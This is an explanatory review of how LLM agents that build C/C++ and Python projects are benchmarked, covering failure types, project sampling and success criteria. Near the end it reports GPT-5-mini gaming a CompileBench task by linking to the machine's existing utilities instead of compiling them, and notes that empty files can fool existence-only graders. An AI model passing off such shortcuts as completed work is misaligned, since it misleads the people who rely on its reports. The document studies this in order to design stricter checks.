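# Measuring how well LLM agents build real open-source software, against scripts and human engineers

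## What it takes to build a software project, and how an agent tries

Most open-source software reaches the public as source code, the text that programmers write. A computer cannot run C or C++ source directly, so someone first has to turn it into working programs or libraries (code packaged for other programs to use). Programmers call this work a build, and it includes installing everything the project relies on. In 2025 several research groups published agents to do this work. These agents are large language models (LLMs) that run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Researchers evaluate an agent by giving it the source code of real projects, counting how many it builds, and comparing that number with what simpler software and human engineers achieve.

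Much of the demand for builds comes from security work. A fuzzer, which feeds a program odd inputs until something breaks, needs a program it can run. Tools that examine code without running it often work on an intermediate form that only a compiler can produce. *CXXCrafter* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes analysts who have to rebuild a particular old version of a program to reproduce a known vulnerability. Other researchers want compiled programs in bulk. *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) cites the datasets of binaries (compiled files) used in research on recovering variable names from machine code. Coding agents need builds too, since an agent that repairs a bug in a C++ project cannot run the project's tests until the project compiles.

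### From source code to a working program

A build starts with a copy of the source, usually from a site such as GitHub. The next step is to get the dependencies, which are the other libraries and tools the project needs to build or run. For example, a program that opens PNG images rarely contains its own decoding code and relies on a library called libpng. Developers tend to publish only their own code to keep the repository small, so whoever builds the project has to fetch the libraries separately.

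The next step is configuration, in which a tool inspects the machine, looks for the compiler and the libraries, and writes build instructions to match. The compiler then translates each source file into machine code. To do this, it needs the headers of every library in use, which are short files declaring the functions the library offers. Finally, the linker joins the compiled pieces to one another and to the libraries, producing an executable program or a new library. Papers on build agents often call the whole process "compilation", although strictly speaking compiling is only one of the steps.

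For a project with thousands of files, a build system runs these commands in the right order so that nobody has to type them by hand. Make follows the rules in a file called a Makefile. CMake reads a file named CMakeLists.txt and generates the instructions for Make or a similar tool. Autotools supplies a script called `configure`. The default recipe is `make` for Make, `cmake ..` and then `make` (both run in a new build directory) for CMake, and `./configure && make` for Autotools.

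Yu and colleagues counted more than 20 build systems for C and C++. Neither language has a standard package manager (a tool that downloads and installs dependencies), whereas Python has pip and Java programmers mostly use Maven or Gradle. Conan, vcpkg and other package managers for C and C++ cover different libraries and work in different ways. One project's dependencies may therefore come partly from the operating system's package manager (`apt` on Ubuntu) and partly as source code that must be built separately. Zhang and colleagues found no explicit build system in 10 of their 148 projects.

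Default commands failed on 79 of the 100 popular C and C++ projects that Yu and colleagues tried. In a 2017 study by Foyzul Hassan and colleagues, which Yu and colleagues cite, default commands failed on 86 of 200 Java projects. The samples and machines differ, so the figures suggest that C and C++ projects are harder to build but don't reliably show by how much. Dependencies caused 51 of the 79 C and C++ failures, and for 28 of those 51 projects the documentation never mentioned the missing dependencies.

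Whether a build works also depends on the machine. A project may build on a developer's laptop only because of a library that someone installed long ago and forgot. Evaluators avoid this by using containers, which are isolated, disposable operating-system environments that start from a clean state. Docker is the usual tool for making them. A Dockerfile is a text file that names a starting system, such as Ubuntu 22.04, and lists the commands to run on top of it, so other people can repeat the same steps from the same start, although the files those steps download can still change or disappear. Containers also offer some protection, since a build runs scripts that strangers wrote. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent running these scripts without strong isolation could execute harmful code or expose private data.

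### One missing library

Mozilla's mozjpeg, which compresses JPEG images, uses CMake, so the default recipe is `cmake ..` followed by `make`. Yu and colleagues report that this build fails in a fresh Ubuntu container because libpng is missing.

A CMake project uses the command `find_package(PNG)` to find this library. According to CMake's documentation, the search returns the directory with the headers, such as `png.h`, and the library files for the linker. If the project requires the library and the search fails, configuration stops before any of the project's code is compiled, with a message that begins "Could NOT find PNG" and lists the missing parts. On Ubuntu, `apt-get install libpng-dev` fixes this by installing both the headers and the library. The builder then runs `cmake ..` again, the search succeeds, and `make` can start.

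Error messages are not always so easy to act on, because "could not find" does not always mean "not installed". In *Trouble with FindPNG module*, a post to the CMake mailing list, Dailey (2017) reported the same message even though he had already installed libpng. He had the 32-bit version on a 64-bit system and wondered whether this had confused the search.

Errors also cause further errors. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a log from a project called blitz3d-ng that ends with an error saying `make` has no rule for the target `install`. Working on that error would not solve the problem, which began earlier. Git, which downloads source code, had failed to fetch other repositories that the project includes because the directory belonged to a different user.

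### What goes wrong, counted

Four programmers on Yu and colleagues' team worked through the failures in the 79 projects that default commands could not build and classified every error they met. They recorded 384 errors, nearly five per project.

| Category | Type of error | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Library issues (284) | Library not installed | 263 |
| | Installed, but outside the search path | 10 |
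| | Wrong version | 11 |
| Toolchain issues (64) | Build system too old or incompatible | 6 |
| | Other tools missing or in conflict | 58 |
| Configuration issues (30) | Unsuitable operating system or hardware | 7 |
| | Wrong build commands | 10 |
| | Missing project-specific set-up | 13 |
| Other (6) | Memory, source code or unstable branches | 6 |

Missing libraries make up 68% of the total. The rest is more varied. The speech-recognition project wav2letter needed CMake 3.29.2, but Ubuntu's package manager offered 3.25.1. The game engine gameplay needed extra files from a specific web address.

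The study's set-up raised these counts in some ways and lowered them in others. The programmers began in containers without any dependencies, so the counts include errors for missing libraries that most C++ developers already have. But they had installed the build systems beforehand, so a missing copy of CMake never counted. The counts also don't measure effort. Three projects lacked SDL2, a multimedia library that took one `apt` command to install, while nine projects stopped on errors that the programmers could not resolve.

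Five errors per project is perhaps the more informative figure, because a project builds only once every error is fixed. For illustration, a method that fixed each error with 90% probability, independently of the others, would finish a five-error project only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Many errors also stay hidden until the previous one is fixed, which makes it hard to write the whole solution in advance.

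### The loop that build agents share

Build agents deal with this by trying repeatedly. They gather whatever instructions the project has, write commands, run them in a container, and feed any errors back to the model, which writes new commands. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the model receives an input *C<sub>k</sub>* in round *k* and writes commands *S<sub>k</sub>*. Running those commands yields results *f<sub>k</sub>*, which inform the next attempt. The process ends when *f<sub>k</sub>* counts as a success or when *k* reaches a fixed limit *K*.

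CXXCrafter, Yu and colleagues' agent, divides this work among three modules: a parser, a generator and an executor. The parser gathers information before any build command runs. It records the processor and operating system, and uses an existing scanner to extract the names and versions of dependencies. The scanner reads the files of 21 package managers and also detects library code that developers have copied into a project. To process the documentation, the parser filters files by keyword, has an LLM discard irrelevant ones based on their names and paths, and then has the LLM summarise the rest.

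The parser also chooses which build system to use, which can be harder than it sounds. OpenALPR, a program that reads licence plates, contains both CMake and Python build files. The LLM correctly picked CMake, since the Python files only provide an interface to the main program. The parser also found a recommendation to use Ubuntu 16.04 in the project's README, the introductory file in most repositories.

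Much can still go wrong. A library can have one name in the scanner's output and another in Ubuntu's package list, and a version conflict may appear only during the build. The other two modules handle such cases. The generator uses the LLM to write a Dockerfile, following a template that covers basic tools, dependencies, project-specific settings and build commands. The executor runs the Dockerfile and sends error messages back to the generator, which revises the file. Earlier attempts stay in the model's conversation, but the oldest resolved problems are removed when the text grows too long. By default the loop stops after ten rounds. The executor also uses an LLM to judge whether the project was actually built, because a Dockerfile that omits the `make` command can run without errors and build nothing.

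Everything in this design except the LLM is part of the harness, the engineers' term for the prompts, tools, step limits and recovery rules around a model. CXXCrafter's harness is small, with 1,664 lines of Python and five types of prompt. Yu and colleagues ran it mainly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could swap in other models without redesigning the rest. A build agent's results therefore always reflect both the model and the harness.

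The loop's advantage over fixed instructions is clearest when the source code itself has to change. Zhang and colleagues describe a ten-year-old project, hed, written for an early version of the image library OpenCV. Newer versions had renamed some constants, so the compiler reported the old names as undeclared. Their agent read the errors, replaced `CV_LOAD_IMAGE_COLOR` with `IMREAD_COLOR` in the affected files, and completed the build. A script could do the same only if its author had foreseen that exact problem.

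Their simpler example is Bitcoin's software, where the agent finds that a library called libevent is missing and installs it. Bitcoin Core's *build unix* notes gave Ubuntu users the same fix, so an agent could have read it there or recalled it from the model's training. A remembered fix can go out of date even if the notes are kept current. In June 2026 the developer fanquake (2026), in *Full Libevent removal*, removed the library from the code and documentation for version 32. A model that remembers the old fix will now install something that new versions do not need. That does little harm here, but remembering an outdated version number could easily break a build.

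### Two other designs

Zhang and colleagues' own agent, OSS-Build-Agent, has fewer parts. In an optional first stage, an LLM starts from the README and follows up to three promising links at a time, for at most three rounds, stopping early if it judges the instructions sufficient. One agent then writes the full sequence of commands and a second runs them in a container. *CompileAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate design, in which a master agent uses five tools: a command shell, a file finder, an instruction extractor, web search and a discussion among several agents. The master agent first tries to fix an error alone. If that fails, it can search the web or give the problem to three agents, which compare solutions for up to three rounds.

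The most important difference may be the size of each step. OSS-Build-Agent writes a whole build script and then repairs it, while CompileAgent issues one command at a time. Zhang and colleagues argue that the whole script gives the model useful context, for example when CMake cannot find its input file because an earlier command changed to the wrong directory. In their own case study of that error, however, the agent did not search far enough to find the file, which was in a subdirectory called `src`.

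### Four comparisons

A success rate means little on its own, because any method would score well on easy projects. Evaluators therefore compare an agent with a script, a single answer from a model, other agents, and people.

The script, or heuristic baseline, detects the build system and runs fixed commands without an LLM. Hu and colleagues give the example of OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a tool for fuzzing real projects. If it finds `bootstrap.sh` and `Makefile.am`, it runs `./bootstrap.sh`, `./configure` and `make`, in that order. A project that such a script can build doesn't need an agent. In the single-turn baseline, an LLM writes the build commands once and gets no feedback from running them. Zhang and colleagues give it the README and a list of the files in the project's main directory, then run its commands. If an agent with the same model does better, the improvement comes from the harness, either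 from its loop or from the extra information it collects.

Comparing one agent with another is a comparison of their harnesses, provided that both use the same model and the same projects. The human baseline is how well people do when they attempt the same projects under stated conditions. Yu and colleagues had one for their 100 popular projects because their programmers had already tried to build them all by hand while counting errors. They could also compare the results project by project and find builds that the agent completed and the programmers did not.

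## Choosing the projects

An agent's success rate depends heavily on which projects researchers give it. Yu and colleagues ran a script of default build commands on two sets of C and C++ projects, and it built 21% of one set and 42% of the other. Any benchmark (a set of test projects with a rule for scoring attempts) therefore needs a clear account of where its projects came from. Researchers have chosen projects for their popularity, for their difficulty, and at random. They also have to decide whether to use a fixed version of each project or the newest one.

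### Popular projects

GitHub users can star repositories, and researchers treat the number of stars as a rough measure of popularity. For their Top100 set, Yu and colleagues chose ten categories of software, such as databases, games and audio, and took roughly the ten most-starred C and C++ projects in each. They skipped projects that don't build on Linux, are only partly open source, or aren't complete programs. The set includes the Linux kernel, the GCC compiler, the machine-learning library TensorFlow and the 3D graphics program Blender.

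The evaluation uses popular projects because people who analyse programs often study them. That is a good reason if the aim is to test whether an agent would help those people, but popular projects are far from typical. Zhang and colleagues report that 99.88% of C and C++ projects on GitHub have fewer than 500 stars.

The choice of categories also affects the score. Default commands built five of the ten image-processing projects and none of the ten code editors and similar programming tools. The script's 21% is an average over ten categories of equal size, but people don't need builds from each category equally often.

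Yu and colleagues took their second set from Awesome-CPP, a well-known list of C++ libraries, frameworks and tools. After they removed the projects already in Top100 and those that failed their other criteria, 652 remained.

| Method | Top100 (100 projects) | Awesome-CPP (652 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Script of default commands | 21% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, one answer without feedback | 23% | 33% |
| CXXCrafter with DeepSeek-v3 | 67% | 78% |
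| CXXCrafter with GPT-4o | 75% | 79% |

Popular projects are evidently not always easy to build. Many projects in Top100 are very large, while a small library in Awesome-CPP may need little more than a compiler. The script's success rate was twice as high on Awesome-CPP as on Top100, but CXXCrafter's was nearly the same on both. CXXCrafter's lead over the script was therefore 54 percentage points on Top100 but only 37 on Awesome-CPP. The choice of model also mattered more on Top100, where CXXCrafter built eight more projects with GPT-4o than with DeepSeek-v3. On Awesome-CPP, it built only two more of the 652. The study's overall success rate of 78% combines both sets, and 87% of the projects are from Awesome-CPP.

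Hu and colleagues also favored projects with many stars for CompileAgentBench, the benchmark for their agent CompileAgent. Its 100 projects cover 14 topics and include curl, FFmpeg, OpenSSL and SQLite. The team paid particular attention to whether build instructions were clear. About 70 of the projects have a build guide in the repository, 20 have one elsewhere, such as on a website, and 10 have none. Three people with three to four years of development experience compiled all 100 projects in about 46 hours of work, or roughly half an hour per project. Yu and colleagues' programmers needed about 153 hours for the 79 Top100 projects that default commands could not build, and they still failed on 14. CompileAgentBench is probably the easier set, although the two teams may have counted their hours differently.

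### A random sample

Zhang and colleagues wanted results that would hold for ordinary open-source software, so they chose the projects for their benchmark, Build-Bench, at random. They began with 2.77 million C and 4.23 million C++ repositories on GitHub, dated between April 2008 and January 2024. They removed copies of other repositories, repositories with fewer than 50 stars, and those with words like "homework" or "tutorial" in the name or description. They also excluded the words "solution", "student" and "documentation", which probably removed some serious software too. They drew 385 projects from the remaining repositories.

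The number 385 comes from a standard formula for estimating a proportion:

*n* = *Z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

Here *n* is the number of projects needed and *E* is the margin of error, which Zhang and colleagues set at 5 percentage points (0.05). *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The true proportion *p* is unknown, so they used 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample. This gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.16, which rounds up to 385. If a method built 60% of 385 randomly drawn projects, its true rate across the whole population would probably be between 55% and 65%.

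Twelve graduate students, each with more than three years of experience in systems research, first spent about 150 hours trying to build and label the 385 projects. They excluded projects that were made for another operating system, had nothing meaningful to build, were missing files or dependencies, or had errors the students could not fix. This left 148 projects for the agents.

Solving the same formula for *E* shows what this does to precision. With 148 projects, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 148) = 0.081, or about 8 points. The best agent in the study built 66% of the projects, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 74%. (CompileAgentBench and Top100 would have margins of about 10 points if they were random samples. They aren't, so the formula says nothing about how well they represent other software.)

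The exclusions also limited the sample to software that trained people could build on Linux, leaving 148 projects after 62% of the original 385 did not qualify. The best agent built 66% of the 148, or about 98 projects, which is a quarter of the original draw. The rest of that draw should not all count as failures, since some projects had nothing to build and an agent might have built a few that the students gave up on. But because the benchmark keeps only projects that people could build, it cannot identify any that only an agent can build.

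The reported population size also seems wrong. According to the main text, 6.57 million of the initial 7.0 million repositories remained after filtering. This would mean that the filters, including the 50-star minimum, removed only 6% of them, which is very hard to believe when 99.88% of projects have fewer than 500 stars. The appendix includes sample size calculations for two populations, 6,568,809 and 57,572. The smaller number is less than 1% of the starting total and is a much more likely count of repositories with at least 50 stars. The 6.57 million is probably the count before the star filter, and 57,572 the count after it.

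This hardly affects the sample size, because 385 projects are enough for either population. The appendix adjusts for a finite population of *N* projects by dividing 384.16 by 1 + 383.16/*N*. It gives 384.14 for both populations, but the correct result for 57,572 is 381.6. The mistake matters more for describing the benchmark. If the smaller figure is right, Build-Bench is a random sample from the most-starred 1% of C and C++ repositories. Its projects are obscure compared with FFmpeg but better known than most GitHub repositories.

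### One agent, two samples

With GPT-4o, CompileAgent built 89% of the projects in CompileAgentBench, its own benchmark of popular projects, but only about 50% of those in Build-Bench, which were sampled at random. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Build-Bench is harder and contains a different kind of project. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what makes those projects harder.

A stricter definition of success explains little of the drop. Hu and colleagues required the agent's output files to match the ones people had produced. The 50% on Build-Bench comes from a similar rule, under which every file on an expert's list must exist. When Zhang and colleagues loosened the rule to require just one file from the list, CompileAgent still reached only about 56%, which leaves a gap of 33 points.

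A more promising explanation is documentation. The build guides for Zhang and colleagues' projects may be worse or harder to find, since Hu and colleagues looked for clear ones. Missing guides can't account for the difference. Although Zhang and colleagues point out that little-known projects often lack documentation, they identified a source of build instructions for 136 of their 148 projects, or 92%, compared with about 90% for CompileAgentBench. On those 136 projects, CompileAgent found the right file or web page only 46% of the time.

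Zhang and colleagues also ran their own agent, OSS-Build-Agent, with OpenAI's o3-mini model and no search for instructions beyond the project's README. It built 48% of the projects. When they put the correct instructions directly into the prompt, it built 68%, a gain of 20 percentage points, but still failed on about a third of the projects. If access to the right instructions would help CompileAgent by a similar amount, documentation could explain about half of its drop.

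Poor upkeep probably explains some of the rest. Both teams used Ubuntu 22.04, so an abandoned project had to work with libraries released long after its last update. The hed project, one of the 148 in Build-Bench, has outdated OpenCV code. In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the Microsoft agent of that name, which builds projects in many languages, succeeded more often on small and large repositories than on medium-sized ones. They think small projects are simple to set up, while large ones have both good documentation and regular maintenance.

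The last candidate is memory. A model trained on public text has seen instructions for building famous projects many times, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this inflates scores on popular benchmarks. As an example of such knowledge, Yu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, when asked to build GCC, installed the libraries GMP, MPFR and MPC, which the default commands had not supplied. But models don't seem to remember complete, working instructions for most popular projects. GPT-4o built only 23 of the Top100 projects when it had one attempt and no information from the project's files. It may remember parts of the instructions that become useful once an agent can see which step failed.

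Scripts don't remember individual projects or read documentation, so they offer a check on this, though a weak one. Hu and colleagues' script, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, built 25% of CompileAgentBench. The better of the two scripts that Zhang and colleagues tried built 10% of Build-Bench, or 13% under the looser rule. This suggests that the Build-Bench projects are inherently harder to build, but the teams used different scripts, which may explain part of the gap.

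A comparison between famous and obscure projects cannot by itself separate the effects of upkeep, documentation quality and the model's memory of a project, because all three tend to improve with popularity. To test for upkeep, researchers could compare success rates within Build-Bench by the date of each project's last update. To test for memory, they could change a famous project's name throughout its files, or use projects that first appeared after the model's training ended.

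### When the test projects shape the agent

CompileAgent may also have had an advantage because the same team designed the agent and the benchmark. Hu and colleagues compared four strategies for controlling the agent on the 100 test projects. With GPT-4o, the success rates ranged from 40% to 89%, and they reported the 89% as the agent's result. When a team selects the best of several designs on its test set, some of the winner's lead may come from luck or from a good fit with those particular projects. Luck is unlikely here, since the same strategy also came first with each of the three other models they tried, but the strategy may still fit this benchmark especially well.

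Top100 shaped CXXCrafter more directly. Yu and colleagues used their experience of building these projects by hand to write the agent's Dockerfile template and its criteria for deciding that a build has worked. They also tried different limits on the number of rounds, and CXXCrafter built 69 projects with a limit of five, 75 with the default of ten and 74 with twenty. The agent's design therefore included lessons from the projects it was later tested on, a problem that machine-learning researchers call leakage.

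Awesome-CPP has no projects in common with Top100, so it can be used to check whether this leakage inflated the result. CXXCrafter did slightly better there, but so did the script, so the projects were easier. Counting only projects that the script could not build partly corrects for this. Top100 had 79 such projects. CXXCrafter built 75 projects in total, and the script also built at most 21 of those, so CXXCrafter built at least 54 of the 79, or 68%. The same calculation for Awesome-CPP gives at least 240 of 380, or 63%. Both percentages are minimums, and the remaining projects may still differ in difficulty, but the percentages are close enough to suggest that leakage added only a little, if anything.

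Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by developing OSS-Build-Agent on 70 other projects. A trick that works only on those 70 cannot raise the score on the 148 test projects. The team hand-picked popular projects for development, whereas most of the test projects have between 50 and 500 stars. The team may therefore have prepared the agent for somewhat different problems from those in the test projects. If this mismatch had any effect, it would have lowered the agent's score.

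Agents that keep notes from earlier builds need another precaution, because those notes could contain the answers. The agent in *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts with 667 notes, each recording a past problem, its cause and the commands that fixed it. The team removed from their benchmark any repository whose name matched the source of a note. For a similar agent in *SETUPX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead deleted every note that came from a test project. General lessons still carry over between projects, as both teams intended.

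### Tasks made hard on purpose

Researchers can set difficult tasks on ordinary projects instead of looking for difficult projects. *CompileBench* (Grabowski, 2025) tested 19 models on 15 hand-made tasks. They involve well-known software such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and jq, which processes data files. Some tasks are plain builds, while others require the model to build a Windows program on a Linux machine or get source code from 2003 working again.

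Nearly all the models could build curl with standard settings, and the success rate for a single attempt was 96%. Grabowski then asked for a static build for ARM64. A static program contains the code of all its libraries, so it doesn't need them installed, and ARM64 is a type of processor found in Apple's computers and many servers. The success rate fell to 2%. Only Claude Opus 4.1 ever succeeded. It needed 36 commands to download the source code of OpenSSL, brotli, zlib and zstd, compile them statically for ARM64, and link them into curl. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a program that was for ARM64 but not static.

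These results are from September 2025, and later models may well do better. But the comparison is a cleaner test of difficulty than one between famous and obscure projects, because the project, its upkeep and its fame were the same in both tasks. Only the request differed, and that changed the success rate by 94 percentage points. A benchmark task specified only as "build curl" therefore leaves out much of what determines how hard it is.

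Whoever writes tasks by hand decides how many are easy and how many are hard, so a CompileBench average doesn't estimate how often a model would succeed on software that someone needs to build. The average is still useful for ranking models that attempted the same 15 tasks.

Zhou and colleagues started from an existing pool of 329 Python projects, kept those with tests, and ran a preliminary trial in which an agent tried to set them up. The trial helped them sort the projects by difficulty, and their final benchmark has 44 easy, 37 medium and 19 hard ones. For example, they rated lark as easy because it has few dependencies and is simple to install. They rated acme as hard because it needs closely matched versions of TensorFlow and JAX, and the agent failed to set it up even after several retries.

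The difficulty labels are somewhat circular because they depend partly on how an agent happened to perform. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of building each of 100 equally difficult projects. In a trial run it fails on about 30, and researchers label those as hard. If they run the same agent again, it will build about 21 of the 30. It now appears to do well on hard projects, although neither the agent nor the projects have changed.

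The labels can also favour some agents over others. Projects that one agent failed on will reflect that agent's weaknesses, so an agent with different weaknesses will tend to look strong on them. Zhou and colleagues report that their system's lead was largest on the medium and hard projects. It succeeded on 79% of the hard ones (15 projects), compared with 63% (12 projects) for Anthropic's Claude Code running the same model. A difference of three projects would be fragile even with perfect labels. Grading difficulty by something measurable before any agent runs, such as the number of dependencies or the hours a person needed, would avoid the circularity.

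### Fixed versions and moving ones

The same list of projects can become a different test over time. Yu and colleagues used the latest available version of every project, so anyone who repeats their study this way today will download different code, and some projects may have become easier or harder to build. Bitcoin Core's removal of libevent is one such change. The same problem can affect a comparison between people and an agent if the two sides download a project months apart.

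Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for not fixing project versions, arguing that results then drift and nobody can compare methods fairly. Evaluators avoid this by pinning each project to an exact commit, which is a saved state of its code with its own identifier. For AES-Bench, the benchmark they built for EnvPilot, Chen and colleagues pinned 112 instances in nine programming languages. An instance is one project at one commit, and some projects appear more than once because their requirements changed between major versions.

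Pinning keeps the project's own code from changing, but the libraries and downloads it relies on still change. To test how much a version's age matters, Yu and colleagues took 20 projects that CXXCrafter had already built and picked five commits at random from the whole history of each. CXXCrafter built 81 of these 100 versions. In another test, on the latest five commits of 20 projects, it built 96 of 100. Some of the old versions failed because they needed outdated packages that are hard to find.

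The 15-point difference is a reasonable first estimate of the effect of age, although it comes from few projects. The five versions of one project often share the same problem, so 100 builds carry less information than 100 separate projects would. CXXCrafter could also choose an older version of Ubuntu to suit old code. An agent confined to Ubuntu 22.04 would probably find the old project versions harder. A pinned benchmark can also become harder over time, unless it includes copies of the packages that the projects need.

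Li and colleagues assembled 152 instances in eight languages from SWE-bench and related benchmarks, which measure how well agents fix bugs in real projects. To test agents on code of different ages, they took up to three commits from each project, as far apart in time as possible. This is a good way to find agents that can only handle recent code, but it leaves far fewer projects than instances. The 16 C and C++ instances come from just six projects: jq, MicroPython, Redis, Valkey, fmt and a JSON library by Niels Lohmann. RepoLaunch built 13 of the 16 and CXXCrafter built 11. With so few instances, a lead of two is very weak evidence that RepoLaunch is better at building C and C++ software in general.

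Both of these pinned benchmarks also bring back the bias towards popular projects. AES-Bench accepts only repositories with at least 1,000 stars, six months of steady development and working tests. Its C and C++ projects average about 25,000 stars. These rules exclude the abandoned and poorly documented software that makes Build-Bench difficult. A fixed public list has another weakness because its projects and their solutions can end up in the training data of later models.

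Scores on such projects are already high. With Claude Sonnet 5, RepoLaunch built 90.8% of Li and colleagues' 152 instances, so a better agent could show improvement on only 14. Regularly adding new pinned versions is one way to keep a benchmark useful. Li and colleagues do this with SWE-bench-Live, a collection of bug-fixing tasks for which RepoLaunch prepares the builds. Its multi-language part draws on code changes from July and August 2025 and from March, April, July and August 2026. While creating these tasks, RepoLaunch attempted 997 C and C++ instances, all from repositories with more than 1,000 stars, and built 822 (82%).

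## Deciding whether a build succeeded

RepoLaunch reports an 82% success rate on C and C++ projects, counting a project as built when most of its tests pass. Other teams require only that the build finish without an error, or that it produce a compiled file. The same attempts can score very differently under these rules, so a success rate means little until readers know the success criterion, the rule that decides whether an attempt counts as a successful build.

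### Exit codes and compiled files

A Linux command returns a number called an exit code when it ends, and zero means that the command reported no error. Exit code zero is the weakest criterion in use. It is easy to check and works for any language, but it misses every failure that no command reports, which Yu and colleagues call a "non-error failure". Besides the Dockerfile that omits `make`, they describe LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own computer. Its Makefile has its own error handling, so an agent can build the wrong part of the project without Docker reporting an error.

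A somewhat stronger rule requires the build to produce at least one binary. Zhang and colleagues call this "completion" and give two reasons to distrust it. A failed build often leaves intermediate binaries behind, because the compiler processed some source files before the build stopped. Many projects also include copies of other libraries, and one of those may compile even if the project itself does not.

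Their two stricter measures use the experts' list of expected files for each Build-Bench project. An attempt is a *flexible success* if at least one listed file exists afterwards, and a *strict success* if all do. The table gives some of the results. GHCC is the better of the two scripts the team tried.

| Method on Build-Bench | Some binary exists | Flexible success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
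| GHCC | 30.2% | 13.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o, single answer | 60.8% | 32.4% | 30.4% |
| OSS-Build-Agent with GPT-4o, README only | 56.8% | 41.9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single answer | 64.9% | 39.9% | 37.2% |
| OSS-Build-Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching for instructions | 85.2% | 73.0% | 67.6% |

More than half of GHCC's completions were not even flexible successes, compared with one in seven for OSS-Build-Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Counting completions therefore overstates the script's performance more than the agent's. The agent's completion rate is less than three times the script's, but its strict success rate is nearly seven times as high. Zhang and colleagues give that strict rate as 66.4% in their introduction and 67.6% in their results.

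The choice of success criterion can reverse a ranking. With GPT-4o, a single answer produced some binary more often than the agent did, but the agent was eight to ten points ahead on both stricter measures. A team that counted only completions might have concluded that the agent's loop was useless. Similarly, giving the o3-mini agent the correct instructions, instead of letting it search for them, slightly lowered completions (from 79.9% to 79.1%) but raised strict successes from 63.1% to 68.2%.

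A file can have the correct name and the wrong contents. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a project that generates training tasks for agents that operate computers, rejects any automatic grader that awards points merely because a file exists. An agent could pass such a grader by creating an empty file in the right place.

The strict rule can also fail a good build. An expert's list may include an optional component that the agent reasonably left out. Build-Bench downloads each project again for every run, so a list can go out of date when developers rename a program. The best agent's five-point gap between flexible and strict success probably includes some of these cases as well as truly incomplete builds.

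### Collecting tests and passing them

Many projects come with tests, which run parts of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. The weakest criterion based on tests is that a tool can collect them. For Python projects, the command `pytest --collect-only` loads the test files and lists the tests without running any. Loading a file also loads the libraries it imports, so a successful collection shows that the machine has those libraries, but not that the project works with them.

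Repo2Run, an agent for Python projects, used this criterion. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *HerAgent*, a paper about a newer agent, that Repo2Run scored 86% with GPT-4o on its own benchmark of 420 projects. The RepoLaunch team (a different Li and colleagues) calls Repo2Run's criterion "too lax". When they ran Repo2Run on 42 Python instances from their own benchmark and required more than half of the tests to pass, it built 25, or 60%.

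The stricter rule may not explain the whole 26-point drop. The projects were different, and many of the instances were old versions. The model was probably different too, since the RepoLaunch team used GPT-5 unless they stated otherwise, though a newer model should have raised the score. The original test, which gave 86%, also allowed three attempts per project.

*Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it scores one agent, Graph2Env, on the same 200 Python projects under two definitions of success. Graph2Env reached 81.0% on the measure that Repo2Run introduced and 59.3% on a measure from another agent, RAT. The 22-point gap therefore comes from the definitions.

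Pan and colleagues also point out that a faulty environment can reduce the number of tests used to judge it. For example, if a missing library prevents pytest from loading 300 of a project's 400 tests and the other 100 pass, a careless evaluator would report a perfect score. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues fixed the expected number of tests in advance. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, tried three times to set up each project, and they used the largest number of tests that it could collect reliably. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep extending their own code, similarly gives an agent zero for a step if the build fails or if any group of tests runs fewer cases than it should.

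Requiring tests to pass is a stricter check than only collecting them, but benchmarks differ on how many must pass. Installamatic-Bench requires only one passing test. RepoLaunch requires most tests to pass, including those of the project's core functions. In ExecutionAgent-Bench, which covers 14 programming languages, the numbers of passed, failed and skipped tests must match the expected numbers. This allows for tests that fail even when the build is correct.

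An evaluator can be more certain that a build succeeded when the correct result of each test is known. In the benchmark that Li and colleagues used to compare agents, every instance contains a known bug, and people had already verified which tests fail before the bug is fixed and pass afterwards. If an agent's build reproduces this pattern, the build is very likely complete. RepoLaunch built 120 of the 152 instances by the ordinary rule, and 98 of those also passed this check. SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent, built 95 by the ordinary rule, and 48 of those passed the check, so RepoLaunch's lead grew from 25 instances to 50. The agents also had to write a program to read the test results, and some of the additional failures came from errors in that program rather than in the build.

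Tests can't always show whether a build succeeded. Some tests need a database, a paid online service or a sound card, and some projects have no usable tests. Projects without usable tests account for about 8% of RepoLaunch's failed C and C++ builds. The agent couldn't confirm these builds, so they count as failures even if the software worked.

### Using the program

Most people build a program because they want to use it, and an evaluator can test directly whether the program works. When an agent is asked to build curl, Grabowski's CompileBench checks that the result is a real executable, reports the same version number as the source code, and can make HTTP requests.

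The version number matters because agents sometimes take shortcuts. One CompileBench task was to compile the 2003 version of GNU Coreutils, a collection of basic utilities such as `ls` and `cp`. GPT-5-mini struggled with the old code, then filled the output folder with links to utilities already on the machine, which it openly called a "practical fallback". Where a utility was missing, it linked to BusyBox, a single program that includes its own versions of many of them. Grabowski's checks marked the attempt as failed.

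These links would have passed a strict check of file names. They would also have passed a quick test of whether `ls` lists the files in a folder, because the machine's own `ls` does that. The evaluator needs a test tied to the source code, such as a check of the version number.

Some of the benchmark's other checks may test too little. A programmer who read its code objected that the Coreutils check ran only one utility, `sha1sum`, and only on a short piece of text, and that the check for jq, a JSON processor, never gave it a JSON file. The programmer suggested running the projects' own tests with `make check`. That would be an improvement for recent software, but some of the tests for code from 2003 may no longer work on a modern machine, so the evaluator would first have to find out which ones should pass.

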